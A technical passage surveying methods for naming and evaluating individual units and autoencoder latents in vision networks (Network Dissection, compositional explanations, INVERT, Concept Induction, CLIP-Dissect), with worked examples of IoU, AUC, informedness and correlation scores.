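The gap between the program's labels and human names is largest in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures covered only a minority of what people saw. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the figures down by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the program's labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, where they accepted 96% of the human names. For the 21 scene units, the program did slightly better than people (86% against 81%).

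Some of the disagreements are about wording. For a unit that people called "horizontal lines", the program chose "crosswalk", a likely result when its list of labels is mostly objects. The comparison also favours the human names, because it includes only units whose human names raters had already accepted once. It leaves out the units that people couldn't name, so it doesn't show how often the program gives those a plausible but meaningless label.

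### Rotating the units

Automatic scoring made it practical to test whether it makes sense to name single units. If nameable concepts lie in every direction in activation space, a random mixture of units should be as easy to label as a single unit.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, $r = Qf(x)$, to the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer, making each new "unit" a weighted mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, because the reverse rotation $Q^T$ recovers the original activations exactly. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

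The rotation barely harmed the network's ability to learn its task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

This was early evidence that individual neurons are worth studying, but it only shows that units are better than random directions. A sparse autoencoder searches for good directions, and some of those could be better than units.

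For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random mixture of units looked highly consistent, and only IoU over the whole dataset showed that the mixture matched the concept less well than a single unit did.

### Comparing computed labels with 3,728 human ones

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into realistic pictures. No one has labelled those pictures, so the researchers used a segmentation model trained on human-labelled scenes to assign a class to each pixel.

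To check the results on one layer of a network that generates living rooms, workers looked at the top images for each of the layer's 512 units and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine labels, 3,728 in total. For 201 units, at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

The program gave a confident label, with an IoU above 0.05, to 154 of those 201 units. In 104 cases its label matched the workers' word. Most of the other 50 labels were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 computed labels (97%) and all 201 human labels.

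The 97% excludes the 47 units that people could name but the program couldn't. With those included, the program produced an acceptable label for 74% of the 201 units. The other 311 units had no consensus word, and the check doesn't cover any labels the program gave them.

In the five rejected cases, the human and program labels were based on different numbers of images. One unit's top 20 images mostly highlight sofas, so people labelled it "sofa". Across 1,000 images, most of the highlighted area was ceiling, so the program labelled it "ceiling". Each label fit the images it was based on. The raters' rejection of "ceiling" mainly shows that the label doesn't describe the unit's strongest activations.

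One of the 47 missed units consistently responds to letterboxing, the white bands above and below a picture. The pattern is easy to see in the exemplars, but the segmentation model had no class for it, so the program could not label the unit confidently.

Matching a unit to a label does not show whether the network uses that unit. The 2020 study tested this separately by setting units in a scene classifier to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. At least for this class, the labels are consistent with the units' role in classification.

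### When the right concept isn't on the list

With a fixed list of concepts, the program always picks the best match, however poor. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares the labels that Network Dissection gives the same network's units when it uses two different labelled datasets. Of 123 units that responded strongly with both datasets, 69 received very different labels. Only seven of those 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels, so probably few of the differences arose because a unit was polysemantic and each dataset brought out a different one of its concepts.

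One response is to let the program combine the concepts it has. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so their program starts with the best single concepts, extends each one with every other concept, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU and repeats.

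Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and a formula of ten raised it to 0.17. The longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Across the layer's 512 units, average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten.

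A higher IoU doesn't always mean a better description. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. For example, the lamp channel's IoU for "lamps" is only 0.2/4.8, so adding "OR $c$", for a concept $c$ that never overlaps with lamps, raises the score as long as more than 4% of the area of $c$ is inside the channel's masks. A formula can therefore collect several loosely related concepts that each raise the score slightly.

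Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand and judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Even the meaningful combinations can need a person to interpret them. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes little sense until one looks at the images and sees vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

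The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions. It reports that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best.

### Labels without outlines

Outlining objects is expensive, and many datasets only record what is in each picture. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that needs only those labels. INVERT reduces each activation map to one number and measures how well that number separates images with a concept from images without it. It uses AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than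 guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. INVERT also tests whether the difference could be due to chance. The researchers thought this test was necessary because IoU scores are often so small.

The output units of image classifiers have known correct labels, so they can be used to compare INVERT with Network Dissection. For a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, INVERT found the right class for 73.2% of the units and Network Dissection for 19.2%. The gap was wider for two other classifiers. This is a hard test for Network Dissection, though, because it compares a unit's map with an outline, and a classifier's output unit gives only one number per image. On two segmentation models, whose outputs are maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

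AUC can be high for a rare concept even when the images that activate a channel most strongly don't show it. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 probing images show lamps. If a channel's top 1,960 images contain no lamps and the next 1,000 all do, its AUC for "lamps" is still 0.96. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that AUC fails basic checks of whether a score falls when someone removes correct labels from a concept or adds wrong ones, while IoU passes.

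INVERT can also search for formulas, but it has the same problem with missing concepts. It labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". The researchers then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, labelled separately, and the unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit was among the three with the most weight in the network's decision that an image shows a carton, so the first label had hidden a flaw in the classifier. The researchers knew to try watermarks because earlier work had found this flaw.

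Newer segmentation models make it much easier to try a concept, because they can outline anything a user types in. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced human outlines with those from such a model. On scenes that people had already labelled, average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human outlines, but the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels in that range. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others were errors by the segmentation model, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines.

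The bigger gain was on a classifier of bird species, where no suitable outlines existed. The old method, which used the human-labelled scenes, had produced labels such as "pool table". A hundred participants rated the labels' relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.30 for the new method and 1.51 for the old one. Someone still has to think of the right words for the new method. For example, one scene unit was labelled "trade name" until the researchers looked at its images and added "shop window" to the list.

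### Editing the image to test the match

All of these methods measure whether a unit activates when a concept is present, so they can't distinguish a unit that detects lamps from one that detects the warm glow that comes with them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) address this by changing one thing in an image and checking whether the matching latents switch on or off.

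Sparse autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 latents were trained on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The human labels came from CUB, whose bird photographs are annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO, which labels 80 kinds of everyday object. A latent counted as on for an image if its activation was above zero. The match between latents and labels was measured with $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

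A single latent often covers only part of an attribute, so the method builds small groups of latents. It picks the latent that best fits the labelled images, sets aside the images covered by that latent, then picks the one that best fits the rest. It stops when the group's $F_1$ no longer improves or its size reaches a limit, usually three.

For example, suppose one latent is on for 400 of the 1,000 lamp images and for nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%, so its $F_1$ is 0.57. A second latent is on for 300 of the remaining lamp images and 50 images of other things. Together they cover 700 lamp images with 50 false positives, for a combined $F_1$ of 0.80.

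Taking the latents with the highest individual scores works much worse than the stepwise method, because those latents tend to duplicate each other. With ten latents per group, one COCO autoencoder scored 0.08 this way and 0.34 with the stepwise method, after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. The subtraction matters because untrained autoencoders match the labels better as they get larger, since they have more latents to choose from.

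For the second test, the researchers used an image generator to edit the photographs. In the bird set they changed one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and in the COCO set they removed one kind of object. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs of original and edited bird photographs, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs. People checked every COCO pair that was kept, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so roughly one in ten of the unflagged bird edits may be faulty.

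A group counts as on if any of its latents is on. TAPAScore is the average change in the added attribute's group minus the average change in the removed attribute's group. Suppose that in 100 edits from plain to spotted, the "spotted" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, an average change of +0.35. If the "plain" group switches on 10 times and off 30 times, its average change is −0.20 and the score is 0.55. In the actual tests, untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, as they should.

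An autoencoder that matches the labels well does not always respond well to edits. On birds, TopK autoencoders, a common type that keeps a fixed number of latents on per image, matched the labels better as the number of latents rose to 2,048, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders using CLIP, better matching went with a better response to edits on birds, but on COCO the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both tests and autoencoders of moderate size.

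Groups matched to attributes that no one had edited still switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. The researchers consider these rates low, but for birds this means that about one in five unrelated groups changed, perhaps partly because of faulty edits.

Some of the matches were clearly wrong. The four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one contained no visible ball. Latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the top four images for that attribute showed them. In other cases the labels were wrong. One bird with a visibly striped breast had no "striped" label, so a correct response to it lowered the latents' scores.

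## Testing a name beyond the strongest activations

A name can describe a unit badly even when all of the unit's exemplars show the same thing and every annotator agrees on what it is. To find out how well the name fits, researchers have to check it against images that the annotators never saw.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, did this for AlexNet, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the activations of about 5,200 units on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Every photograph has a class label, so they could check the whole ranking of photographs by activation.

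One of these units, fc6.1199, responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most. That is a precision of 98%, above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required of their annotators' names. But the full dataset has 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the top 60 contain fewer than 5% of them. Another 72 don't activate the unit at all, and the activations for the rest are spread over the whole range in between.

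A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also more images of other things. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues used *informedness*, which is recall plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of images without the concept that stay below the threshold. Informedness is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At its best threshold, fc6.1199 reaches 0.82 for Monarchs.

It sounds less good once the number of other photographs comes in. Since 72 Monarchs have an activation of zero, recall can be at most 1,169/1,241, or 94.2%. With recall that high, an informedness of 0.82 implies a specificity of 87.8%, so 12.2% of the other photographs are above the threshold:

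- Monarchs above the threshold: 1,169
- other photographs above the threshold: 0.122 × 720,295 ≈ 87,900
- share that are not Monarchs: 87,900 / 89,069 ≈ 98.7%

If recall is 90% instead, the share is 98.1%. Gale and colleagues report over 99%, which is slightly too high to be consistent with their other figures, but the conclusion is the same. They call this share the false alarm rate, a term that usually means the share of non-Monarchs that activate the unit, here 12.2%. A unit with a false alarm rate of 99% in the usual sense would have an informedness of about zero.

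The two percentages differ so much because only one photograph in 581 shows a Monarch. If half of the photographs showed Monarchs, about 89% of those above the same threshold would show one. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found in a scene classifier has the same problem. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% is equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. If recall and specificity are both 85.6%, and two photographs in 1,000 show airplanes, only about 1.2% of the photographs above the threshold show one.

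Broadening the name from "Monarch" to "butterfly" would account for at most 6,500 of the 87,900 photographs, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly classes, with at most 1,300 training photographs each.

For every unit tested, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold belonged to other classes. Unit fc7.255, which also responds to Monarchs, had the highest recall before the first false alarm, at 8%. At least one photograph of something else therefore activates it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs do.

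Gale and colleagues also checked units in two newer networks that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 photographs, 300 of them from ImageNet's three bus classes. Nearly all the buses activated these units, and they did so more strongly on average than other images. But for none of the units did buses make up even 60% of the top 100 images, and for several they made up none. (ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene filed under another class may contain a bus. That makes these figures somewhat too harsh.)

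People's agreement on a name was also a poor guide to what a unit detects. In a separate experiment, participants looked at 100 synthesised images for each unit and said whether they shared a recognisable object. At least 80% of participants said yes for fewer than 5% of the hidden units. They mostly agreed on the names for those units, with an overlap of 80–90%. But the name matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only 34% of the time in the last convolutional layer and 23% in the next layer.

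### Useful evidence without a detector

A single unit may not have to meet this standard to be useful to the network, because later layers combine thousands of units. An activation above the best threshold raises the chance that a photograph shows a Monarch from 0.17% to about 1.3%, roughly eightfold. If four units each supplied evidence this strong, and their errors were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 86%. Errors are rarely independent, so a real network would need more than four such units, but that layer has 4,096 units in total.

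Gale and colleagues accept part of this. They think fc6.1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and they grant that how selective a "detector" has to be is a matter of terminology. They also cite a 2018 ablation study by Zhou, Sun and others, which found that removing a network's most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching classes more than of other classes. So the units do carry evidence about the classes they are named after. But Morcos and colleagues reported in the same year that highly selective units were not especially important to their networks. The two groups measured selectivity differently, so their results are hard to compare.

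A photograph that activates fc6.1199 probably shows a Monarch only when the activation is at the very top of the unit's range. Labeling the unit a "Monarch detector" could mislead readers into thinking this holds for any photograph that activates it. A more accurate label is "responds to something common in Monarchs".

### Which scores notice a wrong name

A researcher with labels for the whole probing set can score a name on all of it, but many of the scores in use don't distinguish a good name from one that is much too broad or too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show this with a unit that is active on pets. Their probing set has six images, and the unit is active on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

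| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Precision can't separate "pet" from "animal", and recall can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right name. (The paper swaps the terms precision and recall, because it treats the name as a prediction of the unit's activity rather than the other way round.)

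Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing labels test, they take the correct labels for a unit's concept and delete half of them at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random images until it is twice as common, which imitates a name that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. They required it to fall for more than 90% of units, both for idealised units that match a concept perfectly and for real units, including some from image classifiers and the language model GPT-2.

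To see how scores pass or fail, take a lamp channel that is active on exactly the 1,000 lamp images in a probing set of 50,000. With the correct labels, every score below is 1.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Informedness | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |

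Accuracy hardly moves because 49,000 images neither show lamps nor activate the channel, and they count as correct regardless of the rest. Informedness has a similar weakness on one side, because the 500 active images that no longer count as lamps after the deletion are only 1% of the 49,500 images without the label. The rarer the concept, the smaller these drops become. Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested on idealised units, eight passed when the concept appeared in at least a tenth of the images but failed when it was rare. This matters a good deal for sparse autoencoders, whose latents are meant to be rarely active.

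Five scores passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision never fell in the extra labels test. This is a problem for studies with human judges, who nearly always look only at the images that activate a unit most. As of 2025, the authors knew of no human study that had used any of the five passing scores.

Scores based on average activation also fail. The difference between a unit's mean activation on images with the concept and its mean on other images barely changes when half the labels of a rare concept are missing. Gale and colleagues had already found problems with a similar score, which divides this difference by the sum of the two means. It gave one unit 0.94 out of 1 for a class that supplied only 11 of the unit's top 100 images. Another unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", although the most common class among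 the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan".

Correlation passes for a reason that is easy to follow in the formula. With $a_i$ the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 otherwise, it is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where the bars are means and the sigmas are standard deviations. When half of a rare concept's labels disappear, the sum of products falls by about half, but $\sigma_c$ falls only by a factor of about $\sqrt 2$. So $r$ drops to roughly 71% of its value. When the labels double at random, the sum stays about the same and $\sigma_c$ grows by about $\sqrt 2$, with the same result. Neither effect shrinks as the concept gets rarer. Correlation also uses the strength of each activation, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

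Correlation has to be measured over all the images or a representative sample of them. Researchers often take half the sample from the most activating images and half at random. With 25 images from each group, correlation failed the extra labels test, because oversampling the top images makes it behave like precision. Correcting for the uneven sampling is one way to estimate correlation from few human ratings.

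In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct names are known, such as the output units of classifiers, and checked how well each score ranked correct names above wrong ones. Correlation averaged 0.88 out of 1, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81 each, and precision 0.67. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations ruined cosine similarity's ranking, although later layers can easily absorb such a constant. Correlation avoids this flaw.

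The two tests delete and add labels at random, while people's mistakes depend on what the labels mean. When the authors replaced the random changes with real subclasses and superclasses of ImageNet concepts, they got much the same results. The tests also correspond to the familiar failures of choosing a name that is too narrow, such as "lamps" for a unit that responds to lamps and mushrooms, or too broad, such as "grass" for a unit that responds only to grass near animals.

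As the authors stress, passing both tests is necessary for a good score, but it isn't sufficient. The ranking comparison also relies largely on output units, which may differ from hidden ones.

### Trying the name on new pictures

A name can fit the probing set partly by luck, especially if a program chose it from millions of candidates. One remedy is to treat the name as a hypothesis and test it on newly collected images. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) developed such a procedure in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, and the journal version, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026), extends it.

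They trained a classifier on ten kinds of scene. Of the 64 units in its last hidden layer, 14 never activated, so they named the other 50. Their own naming method, *Concept Induction*, uses formal logic instead of a neural network. For each unit, it takes the images that produce at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation and those that produce at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in these images. A program then searches about two million classes from Wikipedia for one, or a combination, that fits the first group but not the second.

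For unit 1, the program proposed "cross walk". The test of that name went as follows:

1. Search Google Images for the name. This gave 233 pictures.
2. Run 80% of them, here 186, through the network. The name counts as confirmed if at least 80% of these activate the unit at all. For unit 1, 165 did, or 88.7%.
3. Run the remaining 47 pictures, along with pictures found by searching for the other units' names, and compare the activations. Of the crosswalk pictures, 91.5% activated the unit, with a mean of 4.17. Of the others, 28.9% did, with a mean of 0.67.
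4. Check whether the difference could be due to chance, using the Mann–Whitney test. This ranks all the pictures by activation and asks whether those of the named concept are higher in the ranking than chance would put them. For unit 1, the probability of so large a difference by chance was below 0.00001.

Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate the unit were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. Some of the non-crosswalk pictures that activated it showed roads.

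Dalal and colleagues used the same procedure to test names from two other sources. One, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words. The other, the language model GPT-4, received lists of the objects in the images but not the images themselves.

| Source of the names | Confirmed (of 64 units) | Also passed the Mann–Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 |
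| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |

The authors favour Concept Induction because its reasoning can be inspected and its confirmed names are more varied. Its 20 confirmed names include 19 different ones, compared with 14 different names for GPT-4 and five for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 had more units confirmed, but with broad names such as "Street Scene" and "Bathroom", which are close to the ten classes the network was trained on.

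Some units had more than one name confirmed, and these names can't all be good descriptions, which suggests that confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems. Unit 18 passed every step as "slope", "dining" and "Outdoor Scenery", and unit 38 passed as both "bathroom" and "Living Room".

The rule in step 2 is a form of recall, so it doesn't measure how the unit responds to other pictures. Unit 43 passed as "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. It activated for 97.5% of those pictures, but also for 85.4% of the others. The Mann–Whitney test does use the other pictures, but it only shows whether there is a difference, and with 40 pictures of the concept and hundreds of others, even a modest difference can be significant. Its statistic is the AUC in another form, so it has the same problem with names that are too narrow. The result also depends on the comparison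 pictures, which came from searches for the other names from the same source, so "dining" and "slope" were tested against different sets of pictures.

The journal version adds error margins, which are meant to supply the missing information. For each name, they give the percentage of pictures lacking the concept that still activate the unit above various levels. For unit 43, 19.7% of such pictures activate it above 40% of its maximum, and 2.9% above 60%. To check the margins, the authors paid people on Mechanical Turk to mark which concepts appeared in 1,050 scene photographs. Most, but not all, of the percentages were lower for these photographs than for the Google pictures.

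The margins are useful, but the paper misreads them in the way that the Monarch example warns against. Unit 62 has the label "buffet", and 12.4% of pictures without a buffet exceed 20% of its maximum. The authors conclude that an activation above this level is a wrong detection in at most about 12.4% of cases. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 will exceed the level, along with at most 84 of the buffets, since only 83.6% of buffet pictures activate the unit at all. So about 94% of the detections will be wrong. (The margin itself didn't hold up either: in the photographs marked by people, the share was 25.8%.)

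Combining units distinguishes a concept better than using a single unit. Unit 54, one of four that respond to skyscrapers, activates for 98.7% of skyscraper pictures but also for 70.4% of others. All four activate together for 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and only 13.1% of others. This fits the idea that single units carry partial evidence, and it suggests that a name like "skyscraper" may describe the group better than it describes any one unit.

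### Switching units off and forcing them on

None of these tests can show whether the network uses the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues think a full description should cover both what activates a unit and how the unit changes the output, possibly with a different name for each.

One way to study units' effect on the output is *ablation*, which means setting them to zero. Bau and colleagues did this with the four units that mattered most for ski resorts. When they removed the top 20 of 512 instead, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, little better than guessing, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20, ski resort accuracy was still 77.7%. Other classes showed much the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0%, while removing the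 other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on small groups of units for each class. It is weaker evidence for the names, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. Labels such as snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but it is easy to explain a list of labels after seeing it. A stricter test would use the label to predict the effect of removing a unit before measuring it. If a unit detects snow, removing it should reduce accuracy on ski resorts and glaciers more than on kitchens.

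Image generators allow a more direct test, since a unit's effect is visible in the picture. In a network that generates outdoor scenes with churches, Bau and colleagues removed 20 units labelled as trees. More than half of the tree area disappeared, other objects stayed the same, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. They also forced 20 door units on at chosen places. Doors appeared where a door is plausible, such as in place of a window, but not on a tree or in the sky, and the same activations produced different doors on different buildings. So "door" is a fair name for what these units add, but whether a door appears also depends on the rest of the network. Later work forces units on and names them by describing how the output changes.

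A null result from ablation is hard to interpret. The scene network that Zhou and colleagues studied had six lamp units, and removing one may change little because the other five remain. Setting a unit to zero can also do more than remove its information. Zero is the normal state for fc6.1199, which is inactive on 83% of photographs, but one of the "bus" units that Gale and colleagues examined is active on 97% of photographs without buses. Setting that unit to zero puts the network in a state that rarely occurs, and any damage may come from the unusual state instead of the lost information.

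Ablation also cannot correct a name that misdescribes what a channel responds to in the input. If removing the lamp channel lowers the network's score for "table lamp", the network was using the channel as evidence of lamps. But the score would fall in the same way if the channel responded to the warm glow rather than the lamp itself.

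## Letting CLIP choose the name

Network Dissection only works with concepts that people have already labelled in images. CLIP removes this requirement because it can score any word against any image. Its scores can be used to estimate how an annotator would describe each image in a whole probing set, using thousands of candidate words.

### How CLIP matches words and pictures

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two lists have the same length. CLIP's score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so the score is higher when the embeddings point in similar directions.

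OpenAI trained the two encoders together on pictures from the internet and the text that came with them, so nobody had to label the pictures. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes a score for every image with every text. Four pairs, for example, give 16 scores, four for true pairs and 12 for mismatched ones. The step then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs relative to the others.

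The result is a classifier for any set of names. A user encodes "lamp", "bed" and "carpet" as texts, encodes a photograph, and picks the name with the highest score. But CLIP also responds to writing in pictures, so it may name the writing instead of the object, as with the apple that had an "iPod" note on it.

CLIP's training converts the scores of the texts in a batch into probabilities that add up to 1, so a high probability for one text leaves less for the others. This is a slightly awkward fit for naming units, because a single bedroom photograph can contain a lamp, a bed and a carpet. SigLIP, a later model of the same kind, treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so "lamp" and "bed" can both have a probability close to 1.

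### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these scores to name units automatically. Their method needs a network to study, $N$ probing images without labels, and a list of $M$ candidate words. It works as follows:

1. Encode the images and words with CLIP and fill in a matrix $P$, in which $P_{i,m}$ is the score of image $i$ with word $m$.
2. Run the same images through the network under study. For unit $k$, reduce the activation map for each image to its mean, and collect these means in an activation vector $q_k$ with one number per image.
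3. Compare $q_k$ with each word's column of $P$ using a similarity function, and give the unit the most similar word.

With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, $P$ has a billion entries, but CLIP only has to encode 70,000 inputs to produce them. The same matrix can be reused for every unit of every network.

The choice of similarity function makes a huge difference. The obvious choice is the cosine between $q_k$ and the word's column. When Oikarinen and Weng tried this on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, it picked the right name for only 15.9% of units. They think it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their best function, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), picked the right name for 95.0%:

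$$\mathrm{sim}(k,m) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + w_{ik}(p_{im} - 1)\big) - \lambda \log \bar{p}_m$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $p_{im} = e^{aP_{i,m}} / \sum_j e^{aP_{i,j}}$ is the probability that CLIP gives word $m$ for image $i$ when it has to choose from the whole list. The constant $a$, here 10, controls how sharply it favours the highest scores.
- $w_{ik}$ is the assumed probability that image $i$ shows what unit $k$ responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for its 100th, and is 0 for all the others.
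- $\bar{p}_m$ measures how well word $m$ fits a typical unit. For each unit $j$ in the layer, multiply the terms $1 + w_{ij}(p_{im}-1)$ over all images, then average the products over the units.
- $\lambda$, here 1, sets how strongly to penalise words that fit many units.

An image with $w_{ik} = 0$ contributes $\log 1 = 0$, so it drops out of the sum.

Suppose there are three images and two candidate words, "lamp" and "room". To keep the arithmetic simple, the lamp channel's values of $w$ are further apart here than in the real method.

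| Image | CLIP score: "lamp" | CLIP score: "room" | $p$ for "lamp" | $p$ for "room" | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Floor lamp | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Empty hallway | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |

The terms multiply to $(1 - 0.9 \times 0.55)(1 - 0.8 \times 0.60) = 0.263$ for "lamp" and $(1 - 0.9 \times 0.45)(1 - 0.8 \times 0.40) = 0.405$ for "room". On the exemplars alone, "room" would win, since both lamps are in rooms.

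Suppose the layer has one other unit, which responds only to the hallway, with $w = 0.9$. Its products are 0.235 for "lamp" and 0.865 for "room", so the averages $\bar{p}$ over the two units are 0.249 and 0.635. The final scores are $\log(0.263/0.249) = 0.05$ for "lamp" and $\log(0.405/0.635) = -0.45$ for "room", so the channel gets the label "lamp".

The penalty has much the same purpose as showing annotators the least activating images, since it removes themes that run through the whole probing set. It also makes a unit's label depend on the other units in its layer. In a layer with six lamp units, "lamp" has a higher average, so the penalty pushes all six towards other words. This might improve the labels if the list contains "chandelier" and "lantern", but might otherwise make them worse.

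The real values of $w$ differ only slightly, but these differences have a large effect on how much each image counts. With 20,000 words to choose from, $p$ is tiny for any one word, so an image's influence is roughly proportional to $w/(1-w)$. This ratio is 499 for the top image and 32 for the 100th, so the top image counts about 15 times as much.

### Four minutes for five layers

CLIP-Dissect named all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50, about 3,900, in just under four minutes. On the same hardware, Network Dissection took more than four hours, and MILAN, the captioning model that Hernandez and colleagues trained on their human descriptions, took 55 minutes. Three annotators, each spending half a minute on every unit, would have needed nearly 100 hours of combined work.

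Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on output units, whose correct names are known. The fairest comparison with Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 267 of which are labelled in Broden, Network Dissection's image collection. Both methods used Broden's images and list of concepts, but only Network Dissection used people's labels of which concepts appear in each image. CLIP-Dissect chose exactly the right name for 58% of the 267 units, and Network Dissection for 44%.

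Hidden units have no known names, so two evaluators looked at ten exemplars for each of 500 randomly chosen units and judged whether the label fitted. The average score was 0.655, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The paper reports this as a good match for 65.5% of units, but the share of clear matches could be a good deal lower because "maybe" answers also raise the average. Layer averages ranged from 0.41 for the fourth of the ResNet-18's five layers to about 0.81 for the first layer of both networks. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4%.

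In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, three raters per unit scored the labels on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.57. Labels picked at random from the word list averaged 2.61, which is surprisingly high and only about one point below the real labels.

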